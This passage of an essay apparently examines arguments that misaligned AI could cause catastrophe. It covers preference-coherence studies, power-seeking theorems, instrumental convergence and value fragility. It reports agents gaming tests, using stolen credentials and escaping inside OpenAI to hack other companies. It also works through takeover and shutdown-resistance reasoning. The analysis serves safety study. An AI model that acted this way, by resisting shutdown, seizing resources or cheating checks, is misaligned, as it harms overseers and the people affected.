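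In 2022 she guessed that training produced something close to the robot made of rules. That guess no longer fits the best coding agents well. A robot of that kind wouldn't find new routes to its outcome, but some models did when they searched version histories and attacked testing systems. Her broader category still fits these models, because they found ingenious routes to a passing grade in some tests and didn't take the opportunity in others.

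The market argument also has a weakness. Customers avoid a system that harms them, but they may not avoid one that harms other people. Grace herself expects the market to favour more agency than is good for society.

### Do preferences become more consistent with scale?

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (*Utility Engineering*, 2025) tested language models for the consistency that coherence arguments predict. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer, requiring them to answer "A" or "B". They repeated each question with the options in both orders, then looked for the utilities that best explained the answers.

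They treated the utility of each outcome as a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, which gives

$$P(x \text{ over } y) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ turns the gap between the two means into a probability. A model with a clear ranking will produce answers that fit this formula well, even if it wavers over close calls.

Larger models fitted it better. Among the largest, fewer than 1 per cent of randomly chosen triples of outcomes formed a cycle like the one with the fruit, compared with 25 per cent if a model answered by tossing a coin. The researchers also asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

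Some of the preferences were disturbing. GPT-4o's answers implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Larger models were also less favourable to futures in which their own preferences had been reversed, as goal-content integrity would predict. Mazeika and colleagues say this doesn't show that current models actively resist changes to their values.

However, forcing a model to choose can make it appear to have a preference. A model that has no preference about which nationality to save must still name one, and it may choose based on loose associations with the countries' names. Graham and colleagues report that when other researchers added a neutral option, GPT-4o chose it in every comparison.

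In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tried a harder test. They took 100 of the outcomes and wrote seven versions of each, from the least to the most attractive. They then had models choose between each version and 30 fixed alternatives. A model with coherent values should choose a better version of an outcome at least as often as a worse one. GPT-5.4 kept all seven versions in order in only 41 per cent of cases, or 59 per cent when it could reason first. The smaller GPT-5.4 Mini did better, at 54 and 74 per cent, so coherence did not simply increase with size.

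This test is strict because one small dip in the seven results counts as failure. If the results came in random order, about one case in 5,040 would pass. The models can clearly distinguish better from worse to some extent, but they are further from having a single utility function than the low rate of cycles suggests.

The rankings also don't seem to drive the models' work. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, first reproduced the earlier finding with seven models. Utilities fitted to some of a model's choices predicted 94.4 per cent of its other choices. They then asked the models to write competition entries (essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations) and told them that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if their entry won. The model ranked this outcome high in some cases and low in others.

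Judges who didn't know which was which preferred the work done for the favoured outcome 51.2 per cent of the time, no better than chance. The models may not have believed in the sponsor, but they didn't ignore the offer altogether, because their work got worse when the outcome was plainly harmful. Urging the models to try hard worked much better, and the judges preferred those entries 76.8 per cent of the time.

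The finding about scale has held up better when models have to act on their choices. Wang and colleagues made models carry out the tasks they chose, and again found that more capable models had fewer preference cycles and stronger preferences. So there is good evidence that more capable models choose between tasks more consistently, but little evidence that models' stated rankings of world events act as goals.

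### Are the errors of capable models incoherent?

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They wanted to know whether very capable systems will fail by pursuing the wrong goal or by being a "hot mess" that pursues no goal at all. They gave models the same questions at least 30 times and split their errors into two parts:

$$\text{Error} = \text{Bias}^2 + \text{Variance}.$$

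Bias measures how far the model's typical answer is from the correct one, and variance measures how much its answers scatter. A clock that is always ten minutes fast has bias, and one that is sometimes fast and sometimes slow has variance. Hägele and colleagues define error-incoherence as the share of total error that comes from variance.

Researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, two small OpenAI reasoning models and the Qwen3 family on science and general knowledge questions, software tasks and questions about safety. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more of their error came from variance. On the same question, long attempts were about as accurate as short ones but much less coherent, so the difficulty of the questions alone doesn't explain the pattern.

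Larger models were more coherent on easy questions and tended to be less coherent on the hardest ones, though the latter trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small networks to imitate an algorithm that steps towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Increasing the networks' size reduced bias faster than variance, which suggests that they learned which point to aim for before they learned to reach it reliably.

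Hägele and colleagues conclude that future systems are more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a wrong goal consistently.

### Is the measure sound?

Graham and colleagues found a problem with the way the paper measures the effect of size. On multiple-choice questions, if $p_g$ is the share of a model's answers that are correct and $p_m$ the share that go to its most common answer, the error-incoherence of one question is approximately

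$$\frac{1 - p_m}{1 - p_g}.$$

A model that answers correctly eight times out of nine has $p_m = p_g$, so it gets the highest possible score, 1. A model that gives the same wrong answer eight times out of nine and the right answer once scores 0.125, though it is just as consistent in the ordinary sense. As models improve, their most common answer is more often right, so the score can rise even if they waver less.

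Graham and colleagues reanalyzed the data using four other measures, such as how often two answers to the same question disagree. All four fell from the smallest to the largest model in each of three model families, even on the hardest questions. This badly weakens the claim that larger models are less coherent, but it affects the finding about long reasoning less, because the long and short attempts had similar accuracy.

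Critics on web forums raised related objections. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* argues that the paper slides between its technical definition of incoherence and the ordinary meaning of the word. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that the measure combines failures with different causes and remedies. One critic asked whether a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 should reassure anyone. Nearly all of that model's error would count as incoherent, but it would rarely make errors.

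Sohl-Dickstein, who co-wrote the paper, replied that this would be a much better position. He trusts measured trends in error more than thought experiments to predict how superintelligent systems will behave. His reply makes sense if the correct answer in the test is also what people want, since the model would then be reliably doing the right thing. But such a test can't reveal a goal that the model would pursue only in other situations.

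### How both findings can be true

Mazeika and colleagues tested whether a model's choices fit one ranking, without counting any choice as a mistake. Hägele and colleagues started from a correct answer and studied how the model missed it. A model could therefore have consistent preferences and still make inconsistent errors, just as a chess player can want to win every game and still blunder in a different way each time.

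Even if both had measured the same answers, the results could agree. Take two models with these invented figures:

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Total error | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| Error from variance | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Share of error from variance | 25% | 80% |

The larger model's outputs vary less than half as much as the smaller one's, but it has almost no systematic errors, so most of its remaining errors are random. Its failures are therefore more incoherent, even though it is more consistent overall.

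Neither result shows that current models have one fixed goal. Graham and colleagues cite research by Trhlik and colleagues in which the values a model expressed depended heavily on its task. But a model can be dangerous during a task without having a single lifelong goal, and developers have strong commercial reasons to reduce inconsistency. Hägele and colleagues found that averaging many answers to a question reduced variance without affecting bias. They note that this is seldom possible for actions in the world, which can't be undone and retried, but they expect other ways of correcting errors to help too.

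They also divide bias into the gap between a model's behaviour and its training objective, and the gap between that objective and what its designers intended. They believed the objective in their tests was sound. Where it isn't, they worry that greater capability would reduce the other sources of error, so that most of the remaining error would come from the designers' mistake. A very capable and consistent model that had learned from badly written tests would then, like Wiener's bottle factory, reliably produce what its owners had scored but didn't want.

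## Would pursuing almost any goal lead to catastrophe?

Wiener's bottle factory bankrupts its owner but kills no one. Step 6 of the argument for catastrophe is that a superintelligence with the wrong goal would do much more harm, because pursuing the goal would bring it into conflict with people. A paperclip maximizer would clearly have a reason to take other people's steel. It is less obvious why a machine whose only goal was to calculate the digits of pi would come into conflict with anyone.

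The usual answer is instrumental convergence. The pi calculator and the paperclip maximizer have very different final goals, but both need energy, and neither can keep working if someone switches it off.

### Omohundro's drives and Bostrom's thesis

Omohundro argued in 2008 that advanced AI systems would have "basic drives", including drives to protect themselves and acquire resources. Bostrom took up the idea and quotes Omohundro's definition of these drives as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". But he finds the word "drive" misleading, because it suggests an urge that willpower might resist. Most adults, for example, have no drive to file their tax returns, but they do so whatever else they want, because the trouble they would otherwise get into would interfere with nearly all their plans.

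According to Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis, certain things would make an agent more likely to achieve its final goal across a wide range of goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He lists self-preservation, goal-content integrity, better reasoning, better technology and more resources.

The argument for self-preservation goes like this:

1. An agent has a final goal that extends some way into the future.
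2. If the agent still exists then, it will often be able to do something that helps to achieve the goal.
3. So it has a reason now to make sure that it will still exist.

An agent can have a reason to avoid being shut down even if it doesn't fear death or value its own existence. In Russell's example, a robot has to stay running to fetch the coffee. But it has a reason to let a newer robot replace it if the newer one would fetch the coffee faster, and if its goal is only to fetch one cup by noon, it has no reason to stay running after that.

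Bostrom argues that a superintelligence would have reason to want more than a modest amount of resources, because advanced technology could turn matter and energy into things that help with almost any goal, such as faster computers, backup systems and defences. This reason would apply even to a superintelligence without rivals, which would not need wealth for status as people often do. Acquiring resources would also take very little effort. A machine that could build a spacecraft able to copy itself would need only one successful launch to eventually gain a large part of the observable universe. Even a machine that cared only about its home planet could use faraway resources to defend the planet and work out how best to manage it.

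A limited goal doesn't necessarily remove the incentive to acquire resources. Bostrom imagines a machine whose goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it might be 99.9 per cent sure that there are 32 and that they all meet the specification. Each inspection would make it slightly surer, though by less than the one before, so if nothing else is worth doing, the machine will keep checking and acquiring equipment to check with. The example assumes that checking uses nothing the machine values. If the machine gave even a tiny weight to the electricity it used, it would stop once another check was worth less to it than the power.

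The argument is that the machine could have reason to harm people, because they might threaten it and because they are made of matter it could use. A machine whose goal was to calculate digits of pi might cooperate with us for years because that helped it calculate more of them. But if it came to expect that destroying us would produce more digits, Bostrom says, its behaviour "would instantly take a sinister turn".

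Bostrom doesn't claim that every agent will always want more of everything on his list. A machine might arrive after others had taken all the resources within reach. An agent with good advisers may not need much intelligence of its own. He mentions the sea squirt larva, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its brain.

Instrumental convergence also depends on what the world is like. In our world, a few things such as money and electricity are useful for a great many goals, but we can imagine a world in which every goal required its own means. Yudkowsky's article *Instrumental convergence* illustrates convergence with a huge machine strung with superconducting cables. If we came across one, we could tell that technologically advanced aliens had built it even if we didn't know what it was for, because many different purposes would lead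 to the same design.

### Counting reward functions

Some researchers object that an AI system trained by reward need not have a human-like instinct for power. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) set out to show mathematically that a system could tend to seek power without such an instinct. They use a Markov decision process, which is like a one-player board game. The agent is always in some state, as a counter is always on some square. It chooses an action, and what happens next depends only on the present state and the action. The reward function gives each state a score, and $\gamma$ is again the discount factor.

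An optimal policy earns the highest possible total reward. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), treats optimal policies as a reasonable stand-in for highly intelligent agents, then extends the theory to policies that systems learn in practice.

To measure power, Turner and colleagues ask how well an agent could do from a given state, averaged over the many things it might want. Suppose we draw a reward function $R$ at random. Let $V^*_R(s)$ be the highest discounted total the agent could earn starting from state $s$. The power of that state is

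$$\text{Power}(s) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_R\big[V^*_R(s) - R(s)\big].$$

Here $\mathbb{E}_R$ averages over the reward functions we might have drawn. The formula subtracts $R(s)$, the reward for the current state, because the agent can no longer affect it. The fraction in front keeps the result from growing without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

Suppose people are about to shut a machine down. If it lets them, there is only one outcome, Off. If it stays on, it can choose one of three other outcomes, A, B or C. All four are permanent, and we draw their rewards independently from the same distribution, with every number between 0 and 1 equally likely. Each outcome has the same chance of getting the highest reward, so the probability that staying on is optimal is

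$$P\big(\max(R_A, R_B, R_C) > R_{\text{Off}}\big) = \frac{3}{4}.$$

The average reward for Off is 0.5. A machine that stays on can take the best of three rewards, and the best one averages 0.75. The formula gives the same two numbers for power, 0.5 for being off and 0.75 for being on.

The machine in this example usually does better by staying on, because the best of the four outcomes is more likely to be one of the three it can still choose. This is true even though the machine has no fear of death or desire for control.

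The theorems of Turner and colleagues hold even if the rewards aren't drawn independently. Four different rewards, such as 10, 5, 2 and 1, can be arranged among the four outcomes in 24 ways, and 18 of these put the highest reward on an outcome that requires staying on. In more complicated environments, the theorems apply when the options that follow one action include a relabelled copy of the options that follow another, and the agent can't reach either set any other way. At least as many arrangements then favour the larger set as the smaller.

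The key assumption is that we can shuffle the rewards freely, so that no outcome is more likely than any other to be the best. The table shows how the simple example changes if we count outcomes or draw rewards differently.

| Version of the example | How often staying on is best |
| --- | --- |
| Four independent draws from the same distribution | 75% |
| A, B and C always have the same reward as each other | 50% |
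| The machine can choose among nine kinds of shutdown, each with its own reward | 25% |
| The reward for Off is always between 0.9 and 1 | 14% |

The machine is equally intelligent in every row. In the last row, training might have taught it to value obeying shutdown requests. We would have to study how people trained a real system to know which row it most resembles.

Turner and colleagues also conjecture that, when $\gamma$ is close to 1, optimal policies will tend to accumulate resources "to the detriment of any other agents in the environment". This would matter much more to the argument for catastrophe than avoiding shutdown would, but it is an extrapolation that they don't prove.

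### From useful power to the loss of human control

Thorstad separates three claims that people often run together:

1. Power would help to achieve many different final goals.
2. Many different intelligent agents would be likely to seek power.
3. Many of them would be likely to seek so much power that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future.

Someone who knows that money would help them achieve many of their goals may still refuse to rob a bank, even if they could get away with it, because they also value other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. An agent can have several goals, and something that helps with one may interfere too much with the others. So we can't infer that agents will seek power just because it would be useful to them.

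Seeking some power does not imply seeking a catastrophic amount. Nearly everyone wants some money, but few people rob banks, and hardly anyone tries to rule the world. Thorstad thinks most people would find world domination unappealing even if they expected to succeed.

We can put his point in symbols. Suppose a machine could try to take control of the world and would succeed with probability $p$. Let $B$ be how much control would help with its goals, $C$ how much it minds what people would lose, and $F$ what it would lose if it tried and failed. If it maximises expected utility, it will try when

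$$p\,(B - C) > (1-p)\,F.$$

If power is useful to the machine, that only means $B$ is greater than zero, and a takeover requires the whole inequality to hold. $C$ is large in Thorstad's bank example but zero for a paperclip maximizer, because its goal doesn't include people.

The machines in the usual thought experiments all have a $C$ of zero, so Thorstad's strongest claim is plausible for them whenever $p$ is high enough. He can accept this and still ask why we should expect people to build such machines. The answer depends on what training does to a system's goals, which step 4 of the argument was supposed to settle.

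### Thorstad's objections to the theorems

The theorems would help with this problem if they showed that most agents, whatever their goals, would seek a catastrophic amount of power. Thorstad objects that they concern resistance to shutdown instead. A machine that planned to rule the world would certainly resist shutdown, but a machine could also resist shutdown without any such plan.

The definition of power doesn't fill this gap, because it defines power only as how well placed an agent is to get what it wants. An agent that wanted to save the whales or benefit humanity would also seek power in this sense.

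People who can't switch a machine off have already lost some control over it. If the machine could secure its survival only by disabling everyone who might threaten it, it would have a reason to do that. But the theorems don't imply that disabling them would be its best option, and hiding a backup copy might be much easier.

In the next objection, Thorstad imagines that designers replace the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a huge network of harmless states in which the agent might, for example, count sheep. The agent can move freely between these states but can never leave Dreamland. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. In the simple example, if Dreamland offered 97 outcomes and staying in the real world offered three, Dreamland would be best in 97 per cent of draws.

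If agents would go to Dreamland, designers have an easy way to make them safe. But perhaps an intelligent agent wouldn't go, because it would see that all the states in Dreamland are much alike. In that case, counting states is a poor way to predict what intelligent agents will do, and we can't infer much from the fact that shutdown is a single state.

An intelligent agent surely would not be fooled by Dreamland. A paperclip maximizer would find every state there equally worthless, because none of them contains a paperclip. It would avoid ordinary shutdown for the same reason, which depends on what its goal requires rather than on the number of options. The objection therefore doesn't defeat Bostrom's argument for self-preservation, but the argument from counting needs a further assumption about how much the options differ in value to the agent.

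Thorstad also argues that we learn little about how an agent will behave by shuffling its values. Suppose he meets an old lady and can help her across the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her. He values these outcomes at 1, −100, −150 and −500. Helping her is the best choice in only 6 of the 24 ways to arrange these values. The other 18 favour a crime. That is three quarters, the same share that favoured staying on in the earlier example.

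Thorstad's upbringing and his capacity to learn made some combinations of values far more likely than others, so nobody would conclude that he had a three in four chance of becoming a criminal. Adding another hundred possible crimes to the list would not make him more likely to commit one.

He expects something similar of a superintelligence trained on reasonably good data. He says its moral learning could be far from perfect and it would still conclude that eliminating itself would be better than disempowering humanity. But a machine could reach that conclusion without being motivated by it, as Dung's amoralist professor could. Still, Thorstad is right that Turner and colleagues' original model doesn't represent training, so it can't be used to predict which of the possible reward functions real systems are likely to act on.

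### Predicting an agent whose goals we don't know

In "Instrumental Divergence", the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow uses decision theory to study what instrumentally rational agents would do if their basic desires were selected at random. He finds that they would have certain biases. According to Thorstad, one may be a bias towards keeping options open, but Gallow doubts that this would lead an agent to disempower people. A takeover might close off options, because a world where people can't make their own choices would contain fewer agents to interact with. And an agent that prefers to have options won't necessarily do everything it can to protect them.

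Gallow also warns against making the claim true by definition. If "power" means the ability to pursue your ends effectively without giving anything up, then power is useful, but we have learned nothing about AI.

Christian Tarsney, in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, tries to find a definition that avoids this problem. He assumes that an agent maximises expected utility and that we know almost nothing about what it values. Any outcome is as likely as any other to be its favourite, we can't rule out any pattern of preferences, and it isn't indifferent between all outcomes. He then distinguishes three strengths of instrumental convergence. Given a choice between a more powerful position and a less powerful one, such an agent might be

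- at least as likely to choose the more powerful position (weak convergence),
- more likely to choose it (strict convergence), or
- virtually certain to choose it (absolute convergence).

Tarsney understands power as the range of probabilities an agent can bring about. Suppose there are three outcomes, and an agent in a weak position must accept a one in three chance of each. In a stronger position, it could raise the chance of any outcome it chose to one in two, leaving one in four for each of the others. An agent that valued the outcomes at 1, 0.5 and 0 would have an expected utility of 0.5 in the weak position and 0.625 in the strong one. Every agent that isn't indifferent between all three outcomes would gain from moving to the stronger position, so this is a case of absolute convergence.

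If a position adds options without removing any, convergence is strict but not absolute, because the agent may have no use for the added options. Survival usually adds options, since an agent that survives can normally do nothing and let happen whatever would have happened without it. Free information never removes options, because an agent can ignore it. Tarsney adds that extra power may be worth some sacrifice or risk to an agent.

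These results apply directly only when the more powerful position offers everything that the other does, which is rarely true of real choices. For example, a politician who becomes prime minister can no longer go shopping without bodyguards. Tarsney therefore considers looser definitions, on which a position can be more powerful without offering everything the other does. One of these still gives strict convergence, but he proves that no definition can both rank every pair of positions by power and predict which of the two an agent with unknown goals is more likely to choose.

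His proof compares two kinds of power. For example, an agent facing ten equally likely outcomes can either rule one out or make one more likely. If it rules one out, the other nine each have a probability of 1/9. If it makes one more likely, that outcome has a probability of 1/4 and the others have 1/12 each. The table shows the expected utility of each choice for two agents.

| Agent | Rule out one outcome | Boost one outcome |
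| --- | --- | --- |
| Easy to please (nine outcomes worth 1, one worth 0) | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Hard to please (one outcome worth 1, nine worth 0) | 0.11 | 0.25 |

The agent that is easy to please prefers to rule out the one bad outcome, and the agent that is hard to please prefers to make the one good outcome more likely. To predict which kind of power an agent will choose, we need to know something about what it wants, because neither kind is greater in a sense that settles the choice.

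The difficulty disappears if one of the options is absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No position could be better for an agent that maximises expected utility, whatever its goals. Nobody could have quite this much power, but Tarsney shows that nearly absolute power would be nearly as attractive. An agent might still refuse it if its prospects were already very good or if the attempt would require giving up too much.

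The argument from instrumental convergence is therefore strongest for a superintelligence with a good chance of taking over, which is what people who warn of catastrophe usually have in mind. For such a machine, both $p$ and $B$ in the earlier inequality are large. The argument is much weaker for AI systems in a world like today's, where even the most powerful people can't get close to absolute power and seeking power is risky. Someone who thinks many roughly equal AI systems will keep one another in check should find it less convincing.

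One agent can have absolute power without everyone else losing theirs. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who all want mushrooms and green peppers, but each would give way if anyone suggested something else, so each has absolute power over the toppings. Agents become rivals for power when they want different things and won't give way. A superintelligence that shared our values could therefore have immense power without harming us. Tarsney's paper doesn't imply that the goals of real systems will resemble random ones.

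### The charge that the concept is incoherent

Arepo (2026), a pseudonymous forum writer who disclaims expertise in the field, makes a more sweeping complaint in *Instrumental convergence is incoherent*. Arepo thinks people have used the term "instrumental convergence" so loosely that they may never have made a meaningful prediction with it, and suspects that nobody can fix the definition. On the best reading Arepo can find, the concept predicts the behaviour of AI systems poorly. Arepo also places it in a class of broad predictions, made before there was any evidence, that have seldom come true.

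Arepo is right that the term is loose. In his thesis, Bostrom refers to "a wide range" of goals and "many" agents without saying how wide or how many, and he moves from what would be useful to agents to what they will do. A reader could take the thesis as any of Thorstad's three claims. Someone could defend it by showing that money is useful, then treat that as support for a prediction of world conquest.

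But "incoherent" is too strong. Tarsney's three definitions are exact, and he proves that some kinds of power satisfy each of them. Arepo could answer that the definitions seldom let us predict what a real system will do, and Tarsney would partly agree. That makes the concept less informative than its popularity suggests, but it can still be coherent. The poor record of similar predictions is a reason to be cautious, though it matters less once there is some direct evidence.

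The events of 2026 provide some. One case Arepo discusses is the attack by OpenAI's AI agents on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) report that agents began to break loose inside OpenAI in May and to hack other companies in July. Drawing on a description by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, they say that swarms of agents coordinated to cheat on tasks, acquired resources and internet access, investigated their own mortality and sometimes sacrificed themselves.

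This looks like instrumental convergence, since internet access would be useful for cheating on almost any task. Mythos 5 behaved similarly when it used stolen login details to enter a company's database just to solve an exercise. These cases are evidence that an AI system with a mundane goal will sometimes try to use other people's resources.

They don't show how the behaviour came about. An agent might acquire access because it has worked out that access would help, or because similar actions earned reward in training and became a habit. An agent that reasons about whether access helps can be expected to stop acquiring it when it no longer does, but an agent acting from habit may carry on, like the system that collected shields in a world without monsters.

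The self-sacrifice is a harder test of whether the concept predicts anything. It fits Bostrom's point that an agent with other copies of itself has less reason to preserve any one of them, even though it seems to contradict self-preservation. Arepo has a point if both survival and sacrifice count as confirmation. But Bostrom's account does predict that an agent won't sacrifice itself when this helps neither its own goal nor a shared one.

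Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, allows for both explanations of such behaviour. Aristotle held that some things are necessary only for a certain end. A saw, for example, must be hard if it is to cut wood. Similarly, an AI system whose makers have given it a long-term goal will need certain conditions, such as a supply of electricity, to achieve it. Fourie adds that behaviour resembling the pursuit of instrumental goals can arise by accident, from the way training, users' requests and the surrounding infrastructure interact.

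### If only a weak form is true

Suppose survival and resources help with many goals, and capable agents tend to seek them when doing so is easy and doesn't conflict with anything else they care about. This claim is much weaker than Thorstad's strongest claim, and it doesn't imply that pursuing almost any goal would lead to catastrophe. An agent might have a goal that ends at noon, object to harming people, or have no realistic chance of taking over. We would need evidence about a particular superintelligence's goals and opportunities to argue that it would be catastrophic.

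The weak form still means that designers can't make a machine safe just by giving it a goal that sounds harmless. An agent whose goal is to keep a website running has some reason to copy itself, to collect passwords it might need later and to get round an administrator who wants to turn it off. Omohundro's definition allowed that designers could counteract such tendencies, but Tarsney points out that it may be hard to be very confident, before a system is in use, that they have been removed.

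A long record of good behaviour might not provide that confidence. An agent that avoids seizing power because $p$ is low will, for now, behave like one that avoids it because $C$ is high. People could tell them apart by watching what they do when an opportunity arises, but this would be dangerous with a superintelligence.

Nor does the danger require that most agents seek catastrophic power, since one successful takeover would be enough. If developers released 100 systems and each independently had a 1 per cent chance of attempting a takeover, the chance of at least one attempt would be

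$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%.$$

Real systems wouldn't be independent. Many would be copies of the same model, so they might all be safe or all be dangerous. Other systems might also stop the one that made the attempt. But a tendency that is rare among agents can still be a serious problem.

Fourie concludes that people should manage instrumental goals rather than treat them as faults that engineers can eliminate. A bank, for example, accepts that its cashiers want money, so it tries to hire honest people and counts the till every evening. This approach would suit a world in which no AI system could get anywhere near absolute power. It would be much less reliable with a superintelligence, because a machine that could overpower the people checking on it would not have to worry about being caught.

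## How close to human values must a machine's goals be?

A superintelligence that nobody could restrain would do whatever best served its goals, so our safety would depend on what those goals were. In *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky (2009) argues that a machine could share most of our values and still produce a future worth almost nothing if it lacked just one important value.

### Leaving out one value

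One of his examples is a mind that has nearly every human value but lacks boredom, the desire not to do the same thing over and over. It might work out which experience was best and then replay it until the end of time.

A mind that valued the feeling of making a discovery or helping a friend, but didn't care whether it had really done either, would end up with only the feelings. Another might value real discoveries but not conscious experience, and fill the universe with machines that made discoveries without enjoying them. Yudkowsky says he doesn't know whether this last case is possible.

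He doesn't claim that every omission would do so much harm, or that a good future must look human. He would welcome a galaxy full of strange beings whose lives he couldn't understand. But he thinks a wonderfully strange future is something people value, and that it won't come about unless someone who values it works to create it.

Yudkowsky thinks most possible goal-maximising minds would not get bored the way people do. Boredom stops us from settling for the first good thing we find, which might be a reason for any intelligent mind to have it, but he replies that this requires only a limited amount of exploring. A diner new to a town should try several restaurants, but if he cares only about how good the food is, he should eventually pick the best one and eat there every night, though most people would get tired of it.

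### How a good goal can become a bad one

Suppose a machine runs a space colony and has 100 units of energy a day. It can spend energy on making the colonists' lives pleasant or on making them varied. If it spends $p$ units on pleasure and $v$ on variety, let the value of the colonists' lives be

$$V = \sqrt{p\,v}, \qquad p + v \le 100.$$

Under this formula, neither pleasure nor variety is worth anything without the other. The best plan is to spend 50 units on each, which gives a value of 50. But the machine's goal includes only pleasure.

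| Stage | Pleasure (the machine's score) | Variety | Wasted energy | Value to the colonists |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the machine starts | 30 | 30 | 40 | 30 |
| It uses up the waste | 70 | 30 | 0 | 46 |
| It takes most of the energy for variety | 90 | 10 | 0 | 30 |
| It takes all of it | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At first the machine's score and the value of the colonists' lives rise together. An inspector who visited at the second stage would conclude that the goal was working well. After that, the machine can increase pleasure only by taking energy from variety, so the colonists' lives get worse as it gets better at pursuing its goal.

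This is an extreme case of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop being a good guide once people make it a target. A slightly wrong goal may match the right one in ordinary situations, but a very powerful machine will search far beyond them for the highest score.

The fall to zero depends on how $p$ and $v$ are combined. If the value of the colonists' lives were the average of $p$ and $v$, it would be 50 in each of the last three rows, and the loss of variety would not reduce it.

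The kind of mistake the designers make also matters. Suppose they include both values but get the balance wrong, so that the machine maximises $p^{a}v^{1-a}$. It will spend $100a$ units on pleasure. With $a = 0.6$, the colonists' lives have a value of 49, which is hardly worse than the best possible. With $a = 0.9$ the value is 30, and with $a = 0.99$ it is about 10. In this example, leaving out a value completely is a disaster, although getting the balance moderately wrong does little harm.

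Yudkowsky's three examples each leave out a value entirely. In *An even deeper atheism* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith notes Katja Grace's observation that these are rather specific ways for values to be slightly different. Yudkowsky has sometimes claimed more broadly that if you began to alter an exact specification of worthwhile happiness, the value of the result would fall rapidly. Carlsmith hasn't seen anyone work out a rigorous argument for this.

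### A near miss, or nowhere near?

In *The Problem*, MIRI gives the argument from missing values as one of two reasons to expect disaster. Human values are too complex to specify exactly, and a superintelligence with only some of our goals would be liable to act against the others. But MIRI thinks developers can't yet reliably give a machine even an incomplete set of goals.

Yudkowsky and Soares rely mainly on this second problem in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They expect training to produce a tangle of strange preferences, and they say that making "a future full of flourishing people" would not be the most efficient way to satisfy those preferences. They suggest that most alien species would not fill their homes with a large prime number of stones, even if they could have everything they wanted. They think most powerful AIs would have just as little interest in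 a world of happy, free people.

Yudkowsky's older argument is that getting close to human values may not be enough. He says the book makes little use of it because current technology is so bad that "we're not likely to get that kind of close miss". If he is wrong about that, perhaps because systems trained on human writing pick up many human values, the older argument becomes important again.

Neither argument depends on malice. Gary Marcus objected in his review of the book that existing AI systems have shown no malice. Mowshowitz answers in *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that if a machine optimises hard enough for almost any target, the best solution is very unlikely to involve humans.

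### Would an indifferent machine have to kill us?

MIRI compares our position to that of crabgrass on a construction site, and describes three ways a superintelligence that was indifferent to us could kill us. It could use the air, water and sunlight we need to live. It might get rid of us because we could build a second superintelligence with different goals. Or it might kill us by accident, if machines that built copies of themselves produced so much heat and waste that the earth became uninhabitable within months.

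Some critics reply that a superintelligence would have milder options than killing us. People protect themselves from disease with vaccines, keep dangerous animals out with fences and make treaties with their rivals. These critics argue that a superintelligence could surely find a similar way to stop us from building a competitor, and could get its raw materials from somewhere uninhabited.

MIRI also compares a trained AI to a tiger that has learned not to eat its trainer. A slightly smarter tiger would realise that killing the trainer would remove the threat of the whip. The critics say that a really intelligent tiger would realise that the trainer also brings the food.

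They are right that a machine could deal with the threat people pose without killing them, but it would need a reason to prefer a milder option. The tiger has a reason to spare its trainer only while it can't feed itself. MIRI makes a similar reply to the economic argument that even a much more productive party can gain by trading with a weaker one, pointing out that after people invented cars, they turned surplus horses into glue instead of continuing to trade with them.

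However, a machine might have to give up very little to spare us. The earth intercepts only about one part in two billion of the sun's light. A machine that gave human survival even a small weight could leave us that light and still achieve nearly all of its goals. If it gave our survival no weight, it would have a reason to take that light too. So a little concern for people could make the difference between extinction and survival, although it wouldn't guarantee a future we would like.

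Outcomes milder than extinction could also be terrible. A machine might keep us alive in a reserve and exclude us from every important decision forever. According to Asterisk's *More Was Possible*, AI safety advocates widely agree that a superintelligence would be able and inclined to dominate the world, but they disagree more about whether this would lead to extinction.

### Would our own descendants pass the test?

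If small differences in values lead to worthless futures, we should worry about people's values too. Carlsmith says some of his friends would be content with endlessly repeated bliss, or with wonderful experiences that had no connection to reality. Yudkowsky considers both futures worthless, so by that standard, the future these friends would accept is as worthless as one made by a paperclip maximizer.

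Human moral views agree about most everyday cases, but they can lead to very different outcomes when someone takes them to extremes. The writer Scott Alexander, whom Carlsmith quotes, compares them to train lines that share a stretch of track and then end on opposite sides of the map. For example, someone who wants to maximize total pleasure minus suffering and someone who wants only to prevent suffering will both support better anaesthetics. With unlimited power, the first might fill the universe with bliss, and the second might leave it empty of life.

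The same reasoning could make you distrust yourself. If you read a book or fall in love, your values may change slightly, and your future self might then count as a paperclip maximizer too. Carlsmith says nobody has yet defended the convenient hypothesis that all humans would agree if they reflected for long enough.

Carlsmith thinks a great many people would do far better than a paperclip maximizer, even with total power. We don't usually have to find out how people would use that much power, because nobody has it. He suggests that much of the problem comes from imagining any single agent as dictator of the universe, and that it is partly about the balance of power.

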